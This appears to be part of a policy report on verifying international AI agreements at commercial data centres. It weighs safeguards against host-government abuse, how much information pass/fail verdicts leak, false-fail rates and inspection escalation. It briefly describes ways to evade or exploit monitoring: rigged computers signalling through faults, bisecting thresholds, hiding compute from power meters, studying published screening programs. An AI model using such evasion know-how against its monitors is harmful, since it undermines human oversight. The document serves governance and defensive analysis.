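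The RAND paper suggests that the ideal might be to publish some details for scrutiny and keep others confidential. This works less well when the test is applied to a person. If the examples behind a weapons classifier are secret, the public cannot check that they don't include the names of journalists. The parties could use secret tests only on models, to help decide which to approve without involving any customer's data, and use published tests on users' messages. However, people who wanted to misuse an approved model could then study the published screening program and learn to get past it.

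If the software has to change, several parties should approve each change. Before running a program, Cankaya's trusted computers could check that both the inspected side and the verifier have signed it. However, the inspected side in his threat model includes the host, so the host's signature might also count as the operator's. To protect users, the operator would need a separate signature that the host could not supply on its behalf. A third party could also have its own signature, since the enclosure already contains a third party's computers.

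This kind of joint approval has a small precedent. According to Harack, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from each of them. The institute, a government body, could get an answer without seeing the company's data. But the three were cooperating, and their technology was similar to the commercial enclaves that a determined host could attack. Each party whose signature is required also has a veto, so a host that was cheating could refuse to approve the update that would expose it. The parties could refer such disputes to an independent judge. Scher suggests something similar for search warrants, using an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

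The last restriction is to release only a pass or fail for each site, so the host would not receive a list of customers or the hashes of suspicious records. This makes a fail much less useful to the verifier, which would not know which of perhaps thousands of customers was responsible. It could ask for a closer examination, but that would affect every customer at the site.

A more drastic step would be to move the enclosure out of the host country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can examine private records without revealing them. If it were in a neutral country, host officials could not easily interfere with the examination. But the operator would still have the original records, and sensitive data would have to leave the site, which Cankaya's design avoids.

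### A dissident group's chat service

Suppose a 400-member opposition group rents a chat service from a company in the country whose government the group opposes. The members send 2,000 messages a day, mostly to translate witness statements and draft leaflets. The company's data centre handles a million requests a day. Until now, the company has deleted each exchange immediately, but a new treaty requires it to keep records.

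The safeguards in this example are a random sample of 3,200 requests a day, a one-week limit on storage, split keys, a published list of questions and a single result for the site. The verifier draws its sample every hour, and the group's messages are spread evenly over the day.

| What the government wants | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The group's past messages | About 730,000 after a year | About 45 from the past week and up to 83 awaiting the next selection, all locked |
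| A way to find them | An index that may include customers' names | Labels for the type of object only |
| A list of people who discuss protests | A new screening program | A change that the operator, the verifier and a third party all have to sign |
| A report on the group | Hashes that lead to individual messages | A pass or fail for the whole site |
| The group's future messages | An order to copy them | An order to copy them |

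Without safeguards, a ministry could ask for everything the group wrote in the past year. It would probably learn who the active members were, whom they had interviewed and what they were planning. The safeguards would limit the ministry to at most about 130 locked messages, which it could read only with the verifier's help.

The last row is the same in both columns. The government can still order the company to start copying the dissidents' messages, as it could before the treaty. The taps account for traffic that leaves a monitored group of chips, so they might expose a secret feed from those chips. But they might not reveal copying done on an ordinary server before the messages reach the chips. With the safeguards, the dissidents are roughly as safe as they were before the treaty, but no safer.

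### Whether the operator can refuse

Several of these safeguards depend on the operator. Its signature and its half of the key offer some protection if it can challenge a government order in an independent court, or at least tell its customers that it has received one. The government would then have to justify its demand to the court or the customers, and that alone may discourage it from making demands it can't justify well.

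A government that can imprison the company's directors for refusing its orders effectively has the operator's signature and half of the key. It could also order the operator to keep the original keys instead of erasing them. Cankaya thinks commercial suppliers are unlikely to be trusted to defend their products against foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". The only remaining protections against such a government are what the verifier or a third party holds abroad and what the operator has actually deleted.

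An outsider could partly verify the deletion. Filling a machine with random data, as in Cankaya's optional memory check, would show that the old records were no longer on it, but would not reveal a copy in another building.

A country may not fit entirely into one group. A company that can normally go to court may still receive an order it must keep secret, and a small operator may not be able to afford a case that a large one would fight. A treaty is also likely to impose the same procedures on both sides. Negotiators should therefore assume that the operator cannot refuse, and treat any resistance from it as extra protection.

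Employee reports may be the best way to discover misuse that leaves no technical trace. The RAND paper describes a whistleblower programme for a state that might put its workers under video surveillance or tamper with their computers. Various employees would regularly visit a building that the verifier had secured. All visits would last equally long, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. The programme is meant to expose treaty violations, but the parties could extend it to cover misuse of the monitoring system. The host would have to agree, and a government planning such misuse would have a reason to refuse.

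### Power over the chips

The RAND paper also warns that verification without enough restraint could hinder innovation and centralise information and power. It recommends technology that protects confidentiality, thorough vetting of taps and sensors, limits on their functions, and a focus on large-scale computing. It declines to recommend research into better lie detectors because governments could abuse them, although they would make interviews more useful.

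The paper's warning about power applies particularly to equipment that enforces rules as well as checking them. In one proposal, AI chips slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a company for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Alternatively, a known set of chips on the inspected side could issue the licences while the verifier watched, without the power to block them.

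This second arrangement protects a country from foreign interference, but it could make the host government more powerful at home. If the government controlled the chips that issued the licences, it could refuse one to a company whose newspaper criticised it. The verifier would see the refusal but could do nothing about it. A system that only reports results avoids this danger, which is a good reason to keep enforcement out of the monitoring equipment.

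Focusing on large-scale computing is also a limited safeguard. The paper defines large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and says the threshold could be much higher. The system would not cover a group running a model on its own few computers, but it would cover the dissidents in the example, because they share a large data centre with everyone else who uses the company's service.

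### Monitoring as a restraint on the host

Monitoring could also protect people from their government. If a treaty banned AI mass surveillance, foreign inspectors might be among the few outsiders able to detect it. Cankaya's examples of uses to ban already include covert influence campaigns, which governments might run. The RAND paper points out that testing public AI products would not reveal hidden operations such as large disinformation farms, and its examples of possible rules include respect for individual rights. Harack argues that verification could make customers more confident that nobody is copying their data against their will. It could also let countries buy AI services that provably cannot retain data.

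Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI on personal, corporate and state secrets, and that treaties may have to cover even these uses. An agreement that exempted every security agency would do little against surveillance.

It is difficult to find a test for surveillance, because a model that summarises a million intercepted messages does much the same work as one that summarises a million customer complaints. To distinguish them, the screening software would have to read the messages and determine where they came from and whether the people who wrote them had consented. Flexible software that reads private correspondence is also what the host would most like to misuse.

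Surveillance may also use too little computing to be noticed. Suppose a government wants a model to read every message in a country of ten million people, where each person sends 50 messages a day and each message is 50 tokens long. That is 25 billion tokens a day, or about 290,000 a second. If one GPU handles 2,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier leakage estimate, the task needs about 145 GPUs. A threshold of thousands of chips would exclude it. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many smaller companies and universities, whose users the threshold was supposed to protect.

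The argument that monitoring would restrain the host government is stronger when the rule is simpler. Harack suggests that a state could show that its civilian computing served civilian purposes. If a treaty required a commercial site to run only declared work on approved models, a secret surveillance project on the same chips would be a violation whatever its purpose, and the verifier would not have to read the intercepted messages to find it. The government could still move the project to a small site of its own, but it could no longer use the country's largest data centres for it.

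## What the results give away and what follows a fail

The strictest safeguard against a prying host government is to release a single pass or fail for a whole site. Even that result contains some information, and a long series contains more. A fail also causes a problem, because investigating it requires looking at more of what the barrier was hiding.

### The information in a verdict

A yes or no carries at most one bit, and much less if everyone expected it. If a site passes with probability p, each result carries on average

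−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

Suppose a site reports once a day and passes on 99% of days, with each day independent of the others. A pass carries 0.0145 bits, and a fail carries 6.64. The average is about 0.08 bits a day, or 29 bits a year. If passes and fails were equally likely, the results would carry the maximum of one bit a day, or 365 a year.

Even at the maximum rate, a terabyte model would take more than 20 billion years to leak. An encryption key is much shorter, and a saboteur who could choose every daily result could send a 256-bit key in 256 days. However, the site would fail on about half the days, which would attract attention. If the saboteur had to keep fails to 1% of days, sending the same key would take nearly nine years.

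Cankaya's evaluation enclosure releases a verdict only when computers trusted by different parties agree, so it would be hard to dictate the results. But one rigged computer can block a verdict by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If the verifier's engineers rigged it, they will know what the missing verdict means, for instance that the operator's model has more than a trillion parameters. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit. He wants the two sides to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate from the verifier's equipment before they investigate.

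That limit should be low, because the date of a fault can also carry a message. A saboteur who may cause one fault a year, on any day or not at all, has 366 possible signals, or about 8.5 bits. Allowing up to four faults a year raises this to about 29 bits. Combining each month's checks into one result would reduce the signals from a single fault to 13, or 3.7 bits, but the verifier might then wait a month to learn of a violation.

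A verifier can extract a secret much faster by moving the threshold. Suppose it knows only that a training run used between zero and 10²⁴ operations. It asks whether the run exceeded 5 × 10²³ and learns that it did not. It then asks about 2.5 × 10²³ and keeps halving the range. Ten answers narrow the figure to 1/1,024 of the original range, or about 10²¹ operations. The treaty therefore has to fix its thresholds. If the parties later lower the compute cap, they should apply the new cap only to runs that start afterwards, since each revision could otherwise reveal more about the same run.

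Repeating a test can have a similar effect if the measurement varies by chance. For example, if a plutonium test has a threshold of 500 g and a typical error of 50 g, an item that passes 84% of the time probably contains about 550 g. An exact rerun of a model avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time.

The parties also need to consider how much all the answers reveal together. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) studies AI agents that read people's files and deal with outside services for them. It points out that individually harmless disclosures can together reveal a secret, especially if the recipients share what they receive, and proposes budgets for the total leakage. A budget for a data centre would have to cover every answer about the site, including answers to different governments.

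### Why a few bits can matter

A count of bits measures how many possibilities an answer eliminates, but not how much the answer is worth. One fail just before a laboratory announces a new model could be more damaging than years of routine passes. The timing of reports can also reveal information. If a laboratory reports at the end of every training run, and its reports start arriving every week instead of every six weeks, a rival can infer that the laboratory's plans have changed.

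Daley expects analysts to combine such reports with records of power use, satellite images, job advertisements and publications. A series of simple compliance statements could then reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of broken or unavailable chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. He adds that governments have to consider what future AI systems might infer from data that a rival stores today.

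A site could hide when it is busy or idle by reporting at fixed times. A rival's satellites could still see its cooling equipment, but they could do that without a treaty. Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that monitoring a state can already do alone creates no new threat when it is used to check an agreement. The danger comes from the extra access an agreement provides, which inspectors can use to look for military weaknesses. According to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and both governments quietly accepted this.

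Vaynman argues that states will accept intrusive monitoring more readily if they have "demonstrable control" over the information it collects. Control means the parties can limit what an instrument records, in how much detail and how often. For example, if engineers can build a camera with any of several fixed resolutions, negotiators can choose how much detail it records. Control is demonstrable if the monitored state can confirm that the instrument stays within those limits. But the monitoring state may have to reveal how the instrument works, so a verifier that wanted to keep its screening program secret would have trouble demonstrating what the program collects.

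Some information cannot be separated from the evidence of compliance. Vaynman's example is an agreement that requires states to reveal where their military bases are, which also gives each side a list of targets. A register of monitored data centres would create the same problem.

Daley turns Vaynman's idea into a requirement for the whole monitoring system, which he calls "filterability". The system should separate the compliance result from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He wants a technical body to state which attackers the system must withstand, limit how long anyone keeps data, and test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources.

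Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure as evidence that this is partly possible. The work demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He still calls filterability for a complete system facing a hostile state "conjecture". His caution seems right, because the researcher decides what the attacker can see in a bounded task, whereas an intelligence service can add whatever it has collected elsewhere.

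Cankaya's design already meets part of the requirement, since the operator receives a copy of everything that leaves the taps and the enclosure. But Daley is writing about agreements between states. At a commercial site, the host government could learn from a full log of the inspectors' actions which companies and records had attracted attention. The operator should therefore keep the log, and the host should receive only a summary signed by both the operator and the verifier.

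### What a fail can mean

A failed check might result from cheating, a broken disk or a badly written test. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If operators can blame every fail on a malfunction, the checks will not deter them. But Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

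| What the enclosure finds | Possible innocent cause | Possible guilty cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record is missing or does not match its hash | A failed disk or corrupted file | The operator destroyed or altered evidence | The operator fails the check and must account for the record |
| A rerun gives a different answer | Wrong software settings in the record, or a faulty chip | A different model produced the answer | Check the settings and run it again |
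| The computers disagree | A bug in one of them | Someone rigged a computer to block a verdict or send a signal | Withhold the verdict and examine the computers |
| The record and rerun match, and every computer finds a broken rule | An honest mistake, such as using a model after its approval expired | A deliberate violation | Confirm the breach and judge how serious it is |

Only the last row describes a confirmed breach. The others are reasons to look further, although a missing record deserves particular suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. If the parties readily excused lost records, an operator that expected to fail a rerun would lose the record on purpose. The parties could require operators to report losses as they happen, before they know which records the verifier will choose. A loss discovered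 only after the verifier asked for the record would then be more suspicious.

False fails would be common even if each check were very reliable. With 300 checks a day and a false-fail rate of 0.1%, a site would have about 110 false fails a year, and fifty such sites would have about 5,500.

If one site broke the rules in one record out of every 10,000, the same 300 daily checks would find about 11 real violations a year, in addition to the 110 false fails. About ten in every eleven fails would therefore be false. The annual total would rise from about 110 to 121, but it typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, so the increase would be very weak evidence of a violation.

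If the false fails came from random, independent faults, repeating the failed checks would leave only about one in 1,000 of them, or roughly one every nine years. Nearly all 11 real violations would still be flagged. But some innocent faults persist, such as a wrong software version in the operator's records. If a tenth of the false fails were of this kind, 11 would remain each year alongside the real violations, and someone would have to tell them apart. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system before relying on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

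False alarms could also give the host government more power over companies. A ministry that received every unconfirmed fail would have about 110 excuses a year to investigate each operator. It would be safer for the enclosure to repeat a failed check before releasing anything to either government.

### Climbing the ladder

Cankaya calls for a procedure in which disclosure and investigation increase step by step until the parties can attribute the fail to a technical error or to malice. He leaves the procedure itself out of his design because it is partly a political question. A workable version might look like this:

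| Step | What happens | What more it reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | The enclosure runs the same check again | Nothing new if the rerun is exact; otherwise perhaps how close a value is to the threshold | Nobody until the enclosure releases a result |
| Wider check | The enclosure examines neighbouring records and corrected settings | Whether the fault recurs; more users' messages enter the enclosure | The operator and the verifier learn the result |
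| Neutral review | A small international panel reads the disputed records | The contents of those records, and perhaps details of the model | The panel; both governments receive its finding |
| Managed access | Inspectors visit the site under agreed restrictions | The layout, equipment and working routines | The inspectors, and any host officials who accompany them |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go to another site at short notice | Possibly work that has nothing to do with the original fail | The inspectors, and any host officials who accompany them |

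The largest change for users comes at the neutral review, when people outside the company read their messages for the first time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a classifier could label items only as "permitted" or "not permitted", and that a multinational committee could examine flagged items on computers with no outside connection. It also raises the possibility that AI systems might eventually review sensitive material without revealing it to anyone, but they would first have to become more capable and safer. Until then, the operator could remove names before the panel saw a record, and the panel could publish a finding without quoting the record.

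The harder question is who should appoint the reviewers. In *Who Watches?*, a report on a short research project from April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked at who carried out inspections under past arms control agreements. They found that international institutions played an unusually large part when the parties were adversaries, which suggests that an institution's credibility matters. For the near term, however, they recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories directly while states build the international bodies. That would be quicker, but it would make the host government the inspector. A panel drawn from several countries, with no officials from the host, would protect users better. The host might object, since the panel could decide whether the country had broken a treaty. The operator could represent the inspected side instead, as long as it was free to speak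 for itself.

The parties also have to decide whether a fail moves up the ladder automatically or only when a government asks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements on six features, including this choice and how much access inspectors get. An automatic step spares the verifier from making a public accusation, but with 110 false fails a year, sending inspectors after each one would be absurd. Repeat tests and wider checks could start automatically, and the panel could decide whether a visit was necessary.

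In a separate proposal for an AI treaty organisation, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) also recommends continuous monitoring followed by on-site inspection of anomalies. It says the triggers and the rules for access still need to be worked out.

The whole process has to be fast. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A thousand modern chips could reach the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. If each of the first four steps took a week, the run would be almost over by the time the inspectors finished them. Daley wants a rapid challenge procedure and gradually increasing penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

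### What inspectors learn on a managed visit

Managed access means admitting people without security clearance to a sensitive site under agreed rules. The British and Norwegian exercises show how much those rules can affect the value of a visit. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* compares the cooperative visits of 2008 and 2009 with the deliberately difficult one in December 2010.

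In 2010, the hosts searched the inspectors, took away their phones and cameras, and covered anything that might reveal secrets. Escorts kept the inspectors on marked walkways. The hosts also issued the notepads, collected them at the end, and returned photocopies of the notes that security staff had cleared. They refused to let anyone take a satellite-navigation reading or watch a weapon being transported. The safety limits on visit length and group size also had a security purpose, since shorter visits by smaller groups were easier to control.

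The hosts supplied and operated all the equipment, so the inspectors asked to choose the container seals at random. They took one set away for destructive testing, and the hosts carried the other in a clear plastic bag that the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. Both sides lost sight of the seals at times before staff attached them to the container, so the random selection could not guarantee that the seals on the container were the ones the inspectors had chosen. Anyone who removes a suspect disk from a data centre for examination will face the same problem.

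The inspectors achieved their formal objectives, but they could not identify the routes by which someone might take nuclear material out of the building. The cooperative visits had gone better, but a country that has just failed several checks is unlikely to be that cooperative, so the 2010 exercise is probably the better guide to what would happen after a fail. The exercise measured how restrictions affect confidence, but because nobody was hiding a real violation, it could not measure how often inspectors would catch a cheat.

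At a commercial data centre, the operator's staff, rather than government officials, should escort the inspectors and clear their notes. The panel should settle disputes over what the inspectors may take away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and military sites, so that inspections risk exposing fewer unrelated secrets.

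Managed access may not be enough if the evidence points to a hidden site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice of any facility in any member state, which has no right to refuse. It also allows inspectors to interview staff. Scher suggests it as a precedent for AI, but notes that no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of one may still deter cheating. However, a government may hesitate to demand one because doing so is a public accusation, and since nobody has used the procedure, there is little evidence that it would work in a crisis.

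### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a nuclear test ban treaty should allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. More visits would give more assurance, but each was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

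The same choice would arise at a data centre. Suppose repeat tests leave 11 unexplained fails in a year, one of them is a real violation, and inspectors choose at random which to investigate on site. Three visits would have a 27% chance of including the real one, and seven would have a 64% chance. If better tests reduced the unexplained fails to four, three visits would have a 75% chance and four would be certain to include it. Better tests can therefore reduce the disagreement, but whether a 27% or a 75% chance of detection is enough would still depend on what a country could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

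Politicians can also exploit the remaining doubt. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe a dispute about "cavity decoupling", in which a country sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The method was real, but nobody knew how easily a country could use it without leaving other evidence. Opponents of the test ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to cheat and what would happen if the attempt failed. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise cite the A100 experiment, in which researchers hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity from a power measurement. Supporters could reply that a real operator would also have to get past network taps and random reruns.

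Daley fears that such arguments would create a cycle. A country worried about spying restricts what monitors can see. Critics in the other country use the added uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis could make the cycle worse, because software that detects more violations can also infer more secrets.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes that experts test possible ways of cheating before governments commit to a position. They would agree on the assumptions in advance, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and report how uncertain the results were. A panel trusted by both sides could keep the most dangerous methods secret and publish only its conclusions. For the nuclear test ban, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system. Daley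 thinks that would be too slow for AI and recommends short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country. These tests would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement seemed close, though they would not settle how much doubt is acceptable.

The negotiators in 1963 never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only ones that required intrusive inspections. Negotiators on AI could similarly leave out rules about what people use models for. Secret misuse would then fall outside the agreement, but nobody would have to judge users' messages to decide whether a country had complied.
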